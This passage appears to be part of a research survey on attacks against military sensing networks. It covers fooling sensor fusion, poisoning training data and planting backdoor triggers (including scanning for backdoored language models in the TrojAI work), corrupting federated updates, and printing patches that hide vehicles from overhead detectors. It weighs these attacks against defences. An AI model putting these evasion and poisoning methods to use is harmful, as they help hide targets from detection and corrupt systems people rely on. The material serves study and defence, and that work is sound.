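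Adding a third kind of sensor makes the attacker's task harder but not impossible. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey, describes a single object that interferes with radar, lidar and cameras together. The object can cause the fusion system to produce a wrong or contradictory picture. The attack fully succeeds only if the picture is wrong but consistent, because a system can treat a contradiction as a warning.

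None of these experiments made an enemy vehicle look friendly to two sensors at once. They mostly measured hiding, which only requires spoiling the evidence in each image. Imitation would require the visible and thermal evidence to match the same friendly type, which is probably much harder, but there is no success rate to confirm this.

### Training a model to find the odd one out

Yang and colleagues also built a defence by adding a small network that compares the features from the three inputs and estimates which of them, if any, is inconsistent with the others. The model then gives most weight to a fusion that leaves that input out. They trained the new parts on attacked data and tested them against an attacker who knew about the defence.

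| Input under attack | AP on cars, ordinary fusion | AP on cars, with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 91 |
| Colour image | 14 | 85 |
| Lidar depth map | 2 | 88 |
| Camera depth map | 4 | 90 |

On clean data, the defence lowered scores by 3.0 points for cars, 1.6 for pedestrians and 2.3 for cyclists. This loss is easy to justify if attacks are common, but harder for a sensor that may work for months without being attacked. An army can't know in advance how often attacks will happen.

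The comparison works best when the inputs overlap. On street scenes, the network recognised 96 per cent of clean data and identified the altered input 94 to 98 per cent of the time. On kitchen videos with image, motion and sound inputs, it recognised only 67 per cent of clean data and identified 73 to 89 per cent of altered inputs. Sensors that measure very different things are hard to fool together, but they also have less in common to compare. For example, the only information that a microphone and a thermal camera share may be that a vehicle is present.

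The street-scene result also depends on Yang and colleagues having altered one of the two camera inputs without affecting the other. A real painted pattern would appear in both, and the unaltered lidar data, the third input, might then conflict with both. Many visible-infrared systems have only two inputs, so they have no third one to check against when the two conflict.

Training on attacked examples helped less against disguises meant to fool both sensors. In a test on YOLOv8, this training lowered the alignment attack's success rate from 78 to 52 per cent, while two methods of cleaning the input or its features left it at 73 per cent or more. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues found that their clothing still succeeded at least 70 per cent of the time against the eight defences they tried. *A²RNet* (2024) had more success training a network to merge visible and infrared images under attack, and found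 that later tasks using the merged image still worked well.

### Devices that see an object from different places

The paired cameras in these experiments share a platform, a clock and nearly the same view. In an IoBT, the camera may be on a drone and the microphone beside a road. The experiments closest to this arrangement involve self-driving vehicles that share data, usually from lidar. In those experiments, the false data come from a compromised vehicle rather than from a disguise.

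A second viewpoint can help expose false data. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) tested a check in which vehicles compare maps of occupied and empty space. In one real-world case, the attacker inserted a false object into the victim's blind spot. Another vehicle could see that the space was empty, and the check identified the fabrication while the object was still 15 metres from the victim.

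Devices can also disagree without an attack because they have different viewpoints. One behind a wall, for example, will miss a tank that the others see. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) dealt with this by estimating what each device could see at each moment. The system lowers its trust in a device that misses an object in clear view, or reports one that others should see but don't, and gives that device's data less weight in fusion. In simulated city traffic, it identified compromised devices with nearly 90 per cent accuracy and removed 94 per cent of the tracking error that the attacks had added.

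An attacker can evade such checks by making small changes over many frames. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) had a compromised vehicle shift the reported position of a real car by at most half a metre per frame. The true and false positions overlapped so much that existing checks, including Hallyburton and Pajic's, caught fewer than 13 per cent of attacks. The errors still added up, causing unnecessary braking in 75 per cent of scenarios in a driving simulator. A new check that concentrates on the objects most relevant to the next decision caught 58 to 84 per cent of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. That rate matters in a large network because, if one check in a thousand involves a real attack and the system catches 80 per cent of them, only about one alarm in 63 is genuine.

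Zhang and colleagues targeted mid-level fusion, so their attacker had to alter learned features precisely. They regard late fusion as trivial to attack because a compromised device can send a false position or label. Late fusion can limit the damage from a disguise that fools one uncompromised sensor, but it makes it easier for an attacker to falsify data from a captured device.

The results on paired cameras only partly transfer to an IoBT. The finding that one bad input can overrule several good ones probably does, because it comes from how the models combine inputs rather than where the sensors are placed. The disguises' success rates are much less certain to transfer. A disguise would have to work from several directions at once. The clothing did work from every side, but nobody filmed it from more than 15 metres away. Separate devices must also establish that they are detecting the same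 vehicle. If their position data or clocks are slightly wrong, a network may match one truck's sound with another truck's image.

Limited bandwidth does not necessarily rule out these checks. In Hallyburton and Pajic's simulation, each device sent only its position, the objects it was tracking and an estimate of what it could see, which is far less data than an image. If the devices had sent only a label of "friend", the centre could not have worked out which other devices should have seen the same vehicle.

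## Experiments on corrupted training data

Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from, whereas the attacks described so far deceive a model that has finished learning. The enemy has many opportunities to poison an IoBT's data because parts of the network have to keep learning in the field. Kott and colleagues expected that a force using a city's civilian devices would know little in advance about how those devices behave and would have to learn it during the operation.

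### Teaching a network what is normal

Kott and colleagues called learning "a very dangerous double-edged sword" because an enemy can teach the other side that a pattern is normal and then act within it.

Suppose that roadside sensors count trucks each night and raise an alarm if the count is more than 50 per cent above the normal level *m*. This starts at 10, and after each night the system adjusts it towards the new count *x*:

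new *m* = 0.9*m* + 0.1*x*.

An enemy who suddenly moved 40 trucks would set off the alarm. If they instead start with 15 and each night send as many as they can without setting it off, the normal level rises by about 5 per cent a night. After about three weeks it has nearly tripled, and 40 trucks no longer set off the alarm. Checking the sensors for tampering would reveal nothing, because every count is accurate.

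Fixing the normal level at 10 would stop this, but then a reopened market could cause an alarm every night. The vibration tests described earlier also showed why models need to keep learning, since those trained on a quiet day did badly on a noisy one. Slower learning is a compromise, but it only delays the enemy.

A classifier that learns from its own results has a similar weakness. If the network accepts a disguised enemy truck as friendly and stores the image under that label, the next version of the model will train on the mislabeled image and may accept the disguise more readily.

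An enemy with access to the training process can corrupt the model more directly. They can put false labels on genuine examples, so the model learns to classify tanks as trucks. They can plant a trigger (also called a backdoor or Trojan), a pattern that makes the model give a wrong answer when present but doesn't affect its other answers. If many devices train a shared model, a compromised device can also send false updates, which alter the model without leaving false examples for an analyst to find.

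### False labels

Kone, Toutsop and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks in Internet of Things Systems*, tested false labels on network traffic from more than 100 household devices, including cameras, light bulbs and voice assistants. They attacked the devices in several ways, recorded the traffic and trained a decision tree to classify it as normal or abnormal. They then flipped some of the labels and retrained the tree.

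In *Classification and Analysis of Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks in IoT*, Abrishami, Dadkhah and colleagues ran a similar test with a support vector machine, which separates two classes with a boundary. They flipped the labels of the examples furthest from the boundary. In some runs, they flipped only those that belonged to one type of attack. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Share of labels flipped or selected | Kone and colleagues | Abrishami and colleagues, all types | Only flooding from many devices | Only scanning for weaknesses |
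|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 10 | 86 | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| 20 | 74 | 80 | 97 | 95 |
| 30 | 64 | 65 | 96 | 78 |
| 40 | 54 | 58 | 96 | 76 |
| 50 | 50 | 48 | 93 | 74 |

Part of the fall in the household test may come from how the researchers measured it. Kone and colleagues do not say whether they also flipped the test labels. If they did, even a model unaffected by the false training labels would have its measured accuracy fall to about 88, 79, 69, 60 and 50 per cent, because its correct predictions would count as errors wherever the test label was false. Abrishami and colleagues flipped only training labels and saw a similar decline, so false training labels probably did harm the models in both tests.

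The damage also depends on how a model learns. If 40 per cent of labels are wrong at random, a majority vote among 101 similar examples still gives the right label about 98 per cent of the time. A decision tree of the kind Kone and colleagues describe splits the data until each group has a single label, so it can turn one false label into a rule. If half the labels in a two-class problem are wrong at random, no learning method can recover the truth from them. The same one-half limit applies to sensors that send false data.

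A model trained for a military network would also depend on honest labels, and the one-half limit would still apply if the enemy swapped only "friend" and "foe". The percentages would not apply, because the household test involved two kinds of network traffic, one simple model and no defence. An enemy is also unlikely to flip labels at random, because an army that tested its model on trustworthy labels would notice a fall from 98 to 86 per cent and might never deploy the model.

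The runs that corrupted only one type of attack are closer to what an enemy would want. When Abrishami and colleagues flipped only the labels of flooding attacks, overall accuracy stayed at 93 per cent or more, but the number of misclassified flooding attacks rose as they flipped more labels. The truck experiment in *Poisoned Acoustics* showed the same pattern. An army should therefore check accuracy separately for each type of vehicle, especially the types an enemy would most like to disguise.

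Cleaning the labels automatically can add new errors. Abrishami and colleagues tried a method that changes an example's label if most of its nearest neighbours have a different one. After the researchers flipped 30 per cent of labels at random, the method wrongly relabelled about 380 genuine attacks as harmless in each round and missed about 120 attacks whose labels had been flipped. They thought the method might work better when an attacker flips the labels of only particular examples.

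### Planted triggers

An attacker using an adversarial patch has to search for a pattern that exploits a weakness the model already has, whereas an attacker using a trigger chooses the pattern first and trains the weakness into the model. In an early demonstration, a researcher at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory trained a trigger into a copy of a popular vision model within hours. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain* (Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues, 2021), the model labelled a person with a bull's-eye pattern as a teddy bear. It still labelled people without the pattern correctly, and the pattern had no effect on other objects.

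Mike Wolmetz, who managed the laboratory's research on human and machine intelligence, called this trigger "completely undetectable, for now". His warning was fair at the time, but the demonstration included no success rate, and detection has since improved.

A useful trigger has to be rare in ordinary scenes, or it will activate the backdoor by accident and expose it. According to an article from the US intelligence research agency IARPA, quoted by AFCEA, a military patch could be the trigger in a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians. A uniform would suit an attacker well, since only the attacker's own side would wear it. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (2025) gives a civilian example, in which a self-driving car overlooks anyone in a certain company's uniform. The researchers collected about 11,800 images with ordinary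 T-shirts and hats as triggers, and their abstract reports that they planted a backdoor that stopped the detector from drawing a box around the wearer.

Results on military vehicles have been much weaker. For *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO assembled 1,456 public images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a patch to some of the training images and relabelled the objects in them as military trucks. They then measured how often the patch made the trained model misclassify other objects as military trucks. The figures below are for YOLOv10, the newer of their two detectors. The F1 score accounts for both missed objects and false detections, and the best score is 100.

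| Share of training images poisoned (%) | Attack success (%) | F1 score on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 95 |
| 20 | 5–10 | 88–92 |
| 30 | 17–39 | 80–86 |
| 40 | 37–50 | 65–77 |

Even these success rates probably overstate the patch's effect. The poisoned models often mistook clean images for military trucks at least as frequently as images with the patch, so they seem to have learned mainly from the false labels. An army would probably also notice that a third of its labels were wrong. But the dataset was small and most of its pictures were taken from the ground, so the experiment can't rule out better attacks. *BadDet+* (2026) describes its attack as more robust than earlier triggers for object detectors.

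### Finding triggers in 2025 and 2026

An army can look for triggers in the training data or in the finished model. Liezenga and colleagues took the first approach. They trained a model to compress and reconstruct ordinary photographs, assuming it would reconstruct an unfamiliar patch badly. They measured the result by AUROC, the probability that the method gives a random poisoned image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

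Their method scored 0.94 on the military images and 0.97 on two sets of everyday photographs. An existing patch detector scored 0.90 on the military images but only 0.63 and 0.73 on the everyday ones. Three methods for finding faults in factory products did no better than guessing on everyday photographs. The new method needed only 99 clean military images for calibration, few enough for people to check by hand. However, it could barely detect the smallest patches, and the researchers had inserted every patch digitally.

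An army often cannot inspect the training data, because it may buy a finished model or build on one that somebody else trained. IARPA's TrojAI programme, which started in 2020, therefore concentrated on finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in a model's parameters, and works best on small models. Trigger inversion searches for a small pattern that makes the model give the same wrong answer on many images. If such a pattern is unusually easy to find, someone may have planted it.

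In the programme's two rounds on object detectors, trigger inversion achieved AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.93. Inversion scanners adapted from work on simpler image models took about 50 hours per object detector, while a newer one took a few hundred seconds. But teams tuned their methods to each round, and the methods often worked less well on other kinds of model. Clean models also caused false alarms because they had learned shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that an enemy could exploit without poisoning the training data.

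Triggers that work only some of the time may be harder to find. Reese and colleagues report that four scanners with perfect scores on one set of language models did worse on 12 models with less reliable triggers, in the worst case falling to roughly the level of guessing. On another set of models, which answer questions about a text, most scanners' scores fell by less than 0.05. Neither result necessarily holds for vehicle detectors, but an enemy with many vehicles might accept a trigger that hides only some of them.

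*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method for detecting backdoors whose triggers affect a whole scene. Earlier scanners often missed these because they looked for a local pattern that changed one class into another. The new method examines the preliminary predictions that a detector makes before it discards duplicates. If 30 per cent of the objects in the training data were trucks, about 30 per cent of a clean model's preliminary predictions should be trucks too. Planting a trigger disturbs these proportions, even in pictures without the trigger. Across 288 models, the method distinguished clean models from poisoned ones with an average accuracy of 97 per cent, 27 percentage points higher than the best existing method.

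That figure comes from favourable conditions. For every method, Wang and colleagues chose the alarm threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the models in the test. They also left out models whose triggers did not work well. The check requires the true proportions of the training data, which a dishonest supplier could misstate. Even if the method misses only 3 per cent of poisoned models and wrongly flags only 3 per cent of clean ones, about three-quarters of its alarms will be false when one model in a hundred is poisoned. This share of false alarms is more tolerable for models than for individual sensor reports, because an army buys few models and can examine each suspect one closely.

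Reese and colleagues say that removing a trigger completely without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem, even once the trigger has been found. The safest response is to train a new model from trusted data, which is slow during a war.

### False updates in shared training

In federated learning, each device trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model's parameters. A server combines these updates and distributes the new version. This saves bandwidth, but the server never receives the data, so it cannot check the labels.

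The usual way to combine updates is to take their mean, which lets a single compromised device change the result by any amount. Suppose four honest devices propose changing one parameter by 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and a compromised device proposes −20. The mean is −3.2, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction. The median is 1.0, the same as it would be without the false update. Methods that limit the effect of extreme updates are called robust aggregation.

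As long as fewer than half of the updates are false, the median stays between the lowest and highest honest values. If an attacker controls three of the five devices in the example, the median becomes −20. With fewer devices, the attacker can still push the median towards one end of the honest range in every round, and small changes can add up across a model's many parameters.

Robust aggregation works best when honest devices propose similar changes, which requires them to have similar data. Devices on a battlefield often have different data. Suppose nine honest devices share a model, and only three of them have seen a new type of enemy vehicle. For a parameter that helps to recognise it, those three propose a change of 3 and the other six propose none. The mean change is 1 but the median is 0, so if the updates are combined by median, the shared model learns nothing about the vehicle from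 this parameter, even though nobody has attacked it. A filter that rejects unusual updates would also discard the three devices' changes, because devices with the most valuable new information look like compromised ones.

An attacker can also move the median further when honest devices differ more from one another. If seven honest devices propose −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, their median is 1. Adding two compromised devices that both propose −20 moves it to 0. If the honest proposals had all been between 0.9 and 1.1, the same two devices could have moved the median by at most 0.2. These are arithmetic examples, and the size of the effect in a real network would depend on how much its devices' data differ.

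A server could group devices with similar surroundings and take a median within each group. This would help the three devices that saw the new vehicle, but it would make each median easier to control. An enemy needs 50 of 99 devices to control the median of the whole network, but only five to control the median of a group of nine. The server could also test each new version on trusted examples before distributing it. This should catch general damage, but it could miss a planted trigger, which has no effect on examples that don't contain it.

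Discarding a compromised device stops further false updates but leaves the earlier ones in the model. To remove them, the army would have to restore a version from before the device was captured, which requires knowing when that happened. It would also lose all the updates from uncompromised devices since then.

### Proposals to poison military models

In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, proposes that the United States covertly corrupt the training data of adversaries' reconnaissance and targeting systems, including in peacetime. Under the law on covert action, this would require a presidential finding and notice to Congress. Conti thinks a human agent inside a foreign laboratory or contractor would have the best chance of success. He also warns that adversaries could retaliate, that the United States is exposed because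 it uses open-source, commercial and foreign data, and that an adversary whose poisoned system killed civilians might blame the United States. He describes no case in which anyone has poisoned a military model, and he claims only that corrupted data may make misidentification more likely. The TNO experiment is also a reason for caution, because its attack had little success until the false labels had visibly damaged the model.

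## Trials with printed patterns and real cameras

An enemy who can reach neither the training data nor the camera can still put a printed pattern on a vehicle. Researchers have tested this with real cars, drones and scale models, mostly to hide a vehicle from an overhead camera, with conflicting results. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, called such patterns a "realistic threat", but Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, found theirs "entirely ineffective". Much of the disagreement comes from how a pattern changes between being designed on a computer and being captured by a camera.

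### From the screen to the roof

A printer can't reproduce every colour that a screen can show. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed a chart of 216 colours and scanned it. The printed colours were on average 46 per cent less saturated than the colours sent to the printer.

The pattern also has to fit on a flat part of the vehicle. On a computer, a researcher can paste a pattern across a truck's cab, its cargo bed and the gap between them, but a printed pattern can't be attached that way. Digital patterns can also be much larger than printed ones. One of Hartnett and colleagues' patterns was 160 pixels wide on satellite images with 0.3-metre pixels, so it would have been 48 metres wide on the ground. The largest printed version was 1.2 metres wide.

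The higher the camera, the less fine detail it captures. If each pixel covers *g* metres of ground, a pattern *s* metres wide spans *s*/*g* pixels. With the camera that Shrestha and colleagues simulated, a two-metre pattern is about 71 pixels wide from 20 metres up, 36 from 40 metres and 24 from 60 metres. Their pattern had 256 columns of colour, so at 40 metres about seven columns blend into each pixel. An attacker can use larger blocks of colour, but fewer of them fit in a pattern of the same size.

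Viewing angle matters because a flat pattern on a roof looks shorter from the side. At an angle *θ* from the vertical, its apparent length is multiplied by cos *θ*, which is one half at 60 degrees. In *Patch Attack Invariance*, Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021) of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory inserted flat patches into everyday photographs, turned them away from the camera and tested whether they still made a classifier give a chosen wrong label. The success rate fell steeply near 60 degrees and reached zero by 70 in almost every case, even for patches designed for a wide range of angles.

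That work was a simulation with no printed patterns. Shrestha and colleagues found a similar limit with simulated patterns on vehicle roofs. Against a model that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle, the attack's success rate fell from 29 per cent when the camera was within 10 degrees of the vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. A drone 60 metres up is past that angle when it is more than about 104 metres away horizontally. A force can therefore defeat a roof pattern by viewing the vehicle from further to the side, unless the enemy has also covered the sides.

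Light seems to matter less than height. In Du and colleagues' trial, roof patterns worked about as well in shade as in sun on one car, and better in shade on another. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, success ranged from 11 to 17 per cent with the time of day, whereas success in near-vertical views fell from 69 per cent below 30 metres to 4 per cent above 50 metres. None of the overhead trials included footage of printed patterns in rain, fog or snow.

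### Designing a pattern for many views

The usual remedy is to simulate these changes while designing the pattern. Instead of looking for the pattern that works best in one image, the attacker looks for the pattern *P* that gives the lowest value of

E[*L*(*T*(*P*))],

where *T* is a random change in size, angle or brightness, *L* measures how confidently the model still finds the vehicle, and E is the average over many such changes.

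A pattern that has to work in many views usually works less well in each one. When Lennon and colleagues designed patches for a single upright position, the better ones succeeded almost every time in that position but failed as soon as they were rotated within the image. Among patches designed for every rotation, those with middling performance succeeded roughly 40 to 80 per cent of the time at each rotation.

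Shrestha and colleagues measured the loss of effectiveness more directly on 24 simulated views from almost straight above. Patterns designed for a single view made the model fail every time and miss 47 per cent of the vehicle's pixels outside the pattern. A single pattern designed for all the vehicles and views in the training images succeeded 58 per cent of the time, and the model missed only 6.5 per cent of the pixels outside it. Restricting that pattern to what a printer could produce lowered these figures to 42 and 3 per cent.

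An enemy can't print a new pattern for every frame of a drone's video, so the lower figures are the relevant ones. At 3 per cent, the pattern does little more than hide the part of the vehicle underneath it.

### On the roof or around the vehicle

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared placing a pattern on the roof, in three strips around the vehicle, and in two strips along its sides. They had full knowledge of the model they attacked, a YOLOv3 detector they had trained on everyday photographs and then on overhead images of cars.

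YOLOv3 gives each box it draws an objectness score between 0 and 1, its confidence that the box contains an object. If the score is *s* without the pattern and *s*′ with it, the reduction is (*s* − *s*′)/*s*. The table gives the average reduction and the detector's average precision (AP) when Woo and Lee inserted the patterns digitally. Without a pattern, AP was 56.

| Placement | Score reduction, optimised pattern (%) | Score reduction, random pattern (%) | AP, optimised pattern | AP, random pattern |
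|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 72.59 | 29.06 | 6 | 20 |
| Three strips around the vehicle | 85.51 | 20.65 | 7 | 27 |
| Two strips along the sides | 67.43 | 15.66 | 11 | 40 |

The three strips worked best by score, although the roof pattern was slightly ahead by AP. The strips left the vehicle itself uncovered, but they interfered with its surroundings, such as the road and shadows, which detectors also use.

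The two measures also give different estimates of how much the optimisation achieved. Woo and Lee concluded that the optimised patterns, rather than simple covering, caused most of the effect. The score reductions support this, but a random pattern on the roof lowered AP from 56 to 20, and optimising the pattern lowered it by only another 14 points.

Their finding that simulating weather during design doesn't help also depends on the measure. Patterns designed with simulated rain, snow and fog reduced the score less in all six comparisons, but they also led to lower AP in all six, so by that measure they were stronger.

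Outdoors, the order reversed, and roof patterns did better than strips. Woo and Lee's table credits these outdoor results to Du and colleagues, and the values and total numbers of frames match those in the 2021 study, so the two papers count as one piece of outdoor evidence.

Du and colleagues filmed cars in a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and in a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They printed roof patterns of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, and strips 3.2 metres long that a car could drive between without anyone having to modify it. Because the camera could not capture exactly the same view with and without a pattern, they compared averages:

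ratio = mean score with the pattern / mean score without it.

A ratio of 0.25 means that the detector's score fell to a quarter of its usual level.

| Place | Car | Conditions | Roof pattern | Strips around the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | Grey | Parked, sun | 0.251 | 0.429 |
| Street | Grey | Parked, shade | 0.255 | – |
| Street | Grey | Moving | 0.343 | – |
| Street | White | Parked, sun | 0.285 | 0.748 |
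| Street | White | Parked, shade | 0.197 | – |
| Street | White | Moving | 0.286 | – |
| Car park | Grey | Parked, sun | 0.509 | – |
| Car park | White | Parked, sun | 0.746 | – |
| Car park | Blue | Parked, shade | 0.208 | – |

Woo and Lee highlight the range from 0.197 to 0.343, but this covers only roof patterns in the street. Including the car park raises the top of the range to 0.746. They explain the reversal by saying that a roof pattern moves with the car and stays lined up with it, while strips on the ground depend on exact placement and are easily partly hidden. This is plausible, but it rests on only two measurements of strips.

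A detector can still find a car whose score has dropped. If a car normally scores 0.9 and the detector reports anything above 0.5, the ratio has to fall below about 0.56 before the average score drops below that threshold. The white car in the car park would still have averaged about 0.67. Even when the average is too low, the detector can find the car in individual frames. If the score stayed at 0.9 in a third of the frames and dropped to zero in the rest, the ratio would be 0.33, but at 25 frames a second the detector would still find the car about eight times a second. Du and colleagues also counted how often the score stayed above a threshold, and those results differed between cars too. A system that combines frames before deciding that a road is empty should be harder to fool than one would expect from these ratios.

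### Why a control of equal size matters

Any sheet of paper on a car's roof covers part of the car, so some of a pattern's effect may not come from its design. Testing an unoptimised pattern of the same size in the same place can show whether this is the case.

Du and colleagues tested random patterns only on the computer, although a printed one would have settled whether the optimised designs worked better. In the car park, a random roof pattern on the computer reduced the score by 51 per cent. The printed, optimised patterns reduced it by 25, 49 and 79 per cent for the three cars, so for two of them the effect may have been no greater than that of a random pattern. The street results are more convincing, because printed roof patterns reduced the score by 66 to 80 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for a random pattern on the computer.

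Shrestha and colleagues made the control central to their simulation. They put two-metre patterns on a box truck and two pickups and produced 2,534 test views, from 19 to 63 metres up and at up to 70 degrees from the vertical. They tested 11 models under 13 conditions, because one model finds whatever a text prompt describes and they gave it three prompts. The attackers had full knowledge of two models and relied on their attacks transferring to the others.

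A trial counted as a success if the model detected the vehicle without the pattern but missed it with the pattern. The control was an ordinary cargo marking of the same size, and the net gain is the optimised pattern's success rate minus the control's. The ranges below cover both patterns compared in the main test.

| Type of model | Success, optimised pattern (%) | Success, control (%) | Net gain (percentage points) |
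|---|---|---|---|
| Six that mark vehicle pixels | 1.3–76.8 | 0–17.3 | 1.3–59.6 |
| One guided by text, two prompts | 42.1–56.2 | 32.6–37.0 | 5.1–23.5 |
| Four ordinary detectors | 2.9–6.8 | 1.1–4.9 | 0.4–2.6 |

With the third prompt, "a vehicle seen from above", the model found no vehicles even without a pattern, so there was nothing to attack. The largest net gain, 59.6 points, should also be treated with caution because it came from a model that found only 27 per cent of the vehicles in the first place, and no other model of that type showed a gain above 18.1 points.

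For ordinary detectors, the kind of model attacked in the outdoor trials, the net gain never exceeded 2.6 percentage points. In one case the optimised pattern succeeded 5.3 per cent of the time and the cargo marking used as a control succeeded 4.9 per cent of the time. Without the control, a reader would probably have credited the whole 5.3 per cent to the design.

One model often missed part of the box truck's large, plain body. A grey square on the roof improved the model's outline of the truck in 96 per cent of cases.

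How a defender should respond depends on whether a pattern works because of its design or because it covers the roof. If covering the roof accounts for most of the effect, the enemy needs no knowledge of the model, and keeping the model secret or training it to resist optimised patterns will help little. Training it on vehicles that are partly covered or carry odd loads would help more.

Shrestha and colleagues used the simulation mainly to test whether printing weakens a pattern. They compared a pattern limited to the measured printer colours with one that used an idealised set of screen colours, keeping all the other recorded settings the same, and repeated each design three times. The printable pattern was clearly better against three of the six models that mark vehicle pixels. The screen-colour pattern was better against the text-guided model and two of the four detectors. Tests of eleven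 more patterns ruled out two simple explanations for the difference, the number of colours and their saturation, and the researchers did not settle on a cause.

Shrestha and colleagues designed their pattern around the printer's colours from the start. In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, researchers changed the colours of a simulated camouflage after designing it, and it lost most of its effect. This difference would explain why the results seem to conflict. Limited colours may therefore be a small obstacle to an attacker who measures the printer first.

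### A physical test that found no transfer

Shrestha and colleagues also printed their pattern and put it on two die-cast model vehicles. Scale models can stand in for real ones because an object of length *L* at distance *d* appears in a photograph with a length of

*fL*/*d*,

where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. Shrinking the object and the distance by the same factor leaves the image the same size. The researchers photographed each model with and without the pattern from the same position, making 24 pairs. In 21 pairs, the distance corresponded to a height within the simulated range. The detector found the vehicle in all 21 photographs without the pattern, and it also found it in all 21 with the pattern.

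If the trials were independent, 21 failures in a row rule out a true success rate above 13.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. At a success rate of *p*, the chance of 21 straight failures is (1 − *p*)²¹, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* = 0.133. The simulated rate for near-vertical views was 12.1 per cent, which would still produce 21 straight failures about 7 per cent of the time, so the test can't exclude it.

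The 21 pairs also came from only seven camera positions. If photographs from one position tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to seven independent attempts than to 21, which raises the bound to 35 per cent. The researchers estimate that a proper test would need around a hundred pairs.

One printed pattern did succeed, lowering the detector's score for the vehicle from 0.570 to 0.356 in a photograph taken from closer than the simulated range. This fits the finding from simulation that patterns work best from low heights, but one success isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

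The researchers photographed the model vehicles indoors and on a driveway, with the pattern on a pickup's cargo bed and the camera almost directly above. They say nobody should cite the bound as evidence about full-sized vehicles outdoors, where materials, air and a moving camera could change the result.

### Why the trials disagree

Hartnett and colleagues had the clearest failure with a full-sized vehicle. They hired a drone photographer to film a Jeep on a desert property in California, with patterns on its roof and on the ground along its route. In 22 video sequences, they found no frame in which a pattern worked as intended.

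| | Du and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues | Shrestha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Three cars | One Jeep | Two die-cast models |
| Camera height | 40 and 60 m | Mostly about 120 m | Equivalent of 21–49 m |
| Detector | YOLOv3 | Four versions of Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
| Images used to design the pattern | Photographs of the same two places | Existing sets of overhead images | A simulated city |
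| Design for varied views | Yes | Size only, for one pattern | Yes |
| Unoptimised control | On the computer only | On the computer only | In simulation only |
| Measure | Average score | Inspection of frames | Share of vehicles missed |
| Result | Score fell by 25–80 per cent | No visible effect | None missed in 21 pairs |

The patterns' small size in the images probably explains most of their failure in the desert. With a typical wide-angle drone lens, a 1.2-metre pattern seen from 120 metres is only about 11 pixels wide, far too small to show a design of 160 by 160 pixels. Hartnett and colleagues checked for other causes and found that the printed patterns did produce false detections in close-up phone photographs, and that digital patterns worked when inserted into the desert images. In one digital example, shrinking the pattern by about a tenth removed its effect. They designed one pattern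 to tolerate changes in size, but it did no better.

Their patterns also had a different purpose from Du and colleagues'. They were meant to attract false detections and draw the model's attention away from real objects nearby. A working pattern on the Jeep's roof would have replaced one detection with several, so it would have done little to hide the vehicle. The Jeep trial is therefore good evidence that a pattern designed at one scale can fail at another, but weaker evidence about patterns designed to suppress detection of the vehicle that carries them.

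Du and colleagues gave the attacker much better conditions. They knew the detector completely and designed each pattern using photographs of the test site, taken from the height at which they would film. An enemy who had captured a copy of the model might manage this at a checkpoint watched by a fixed camera. It would be much harder along a whole road with drones arriving at different heights.

The measures differ too. If a score fell from 0.9 to 0.6, Du and colleagues would record a one-third reduction, while a test that counts missed vehicles at a threshold of 0.5 would count no miss. But this can't explain the whole disagreement. In the scale-model test, the average score fell by only 0.024, mostly because of one camera position. The models usually scored at least 0.95 without the pattern, so the ratio by Du and colleagues' measure would be about 0.97, a much weaker effect than any in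 the street or the car park. Du and colleagues' pattern suited one detector and one place, while Shrestha and colleagues' had to work on different vehicles and two kinds of model, and still resemble a cargo marking.

Shrestha and colleagues cite work by Hartnett and colleagues and by Woo and Lee as independent evidence of a gap between digital and physical results. Only the work by Hartnett and colleagues supports the claim that digital results fail to transfer to physical tests. Woo and Lee's outdoor figures are the 2021 ones, in which the printed patterns did lower the detector's scores.

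Printed patterns have worked better at ground level. In a simple test for *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers filmed a pedestrian from a car moving at about 7 kilometres an hour. The detector reliably found the person holding blank paper, with confidence above 0.9, but failed to when an A4 sheet carried the optimised pattern. The blank sheet is a useful control, although an unoptimised printed pattern would have been a closer one. The camera can capture most of the pattern's detail at this range, so the test is weak evidence of how the pattern would perform against a drone at 120 metres.

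Military cameras may be much further away still. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) tested how a digital attack depends on a vehicle's type, orientation, position and scale, using video of military and civilian vehicles at 1,000 to 5,000 metres, far beyond the distances in any of the printed-pattern trials.

### Hiding is not passing as a friend

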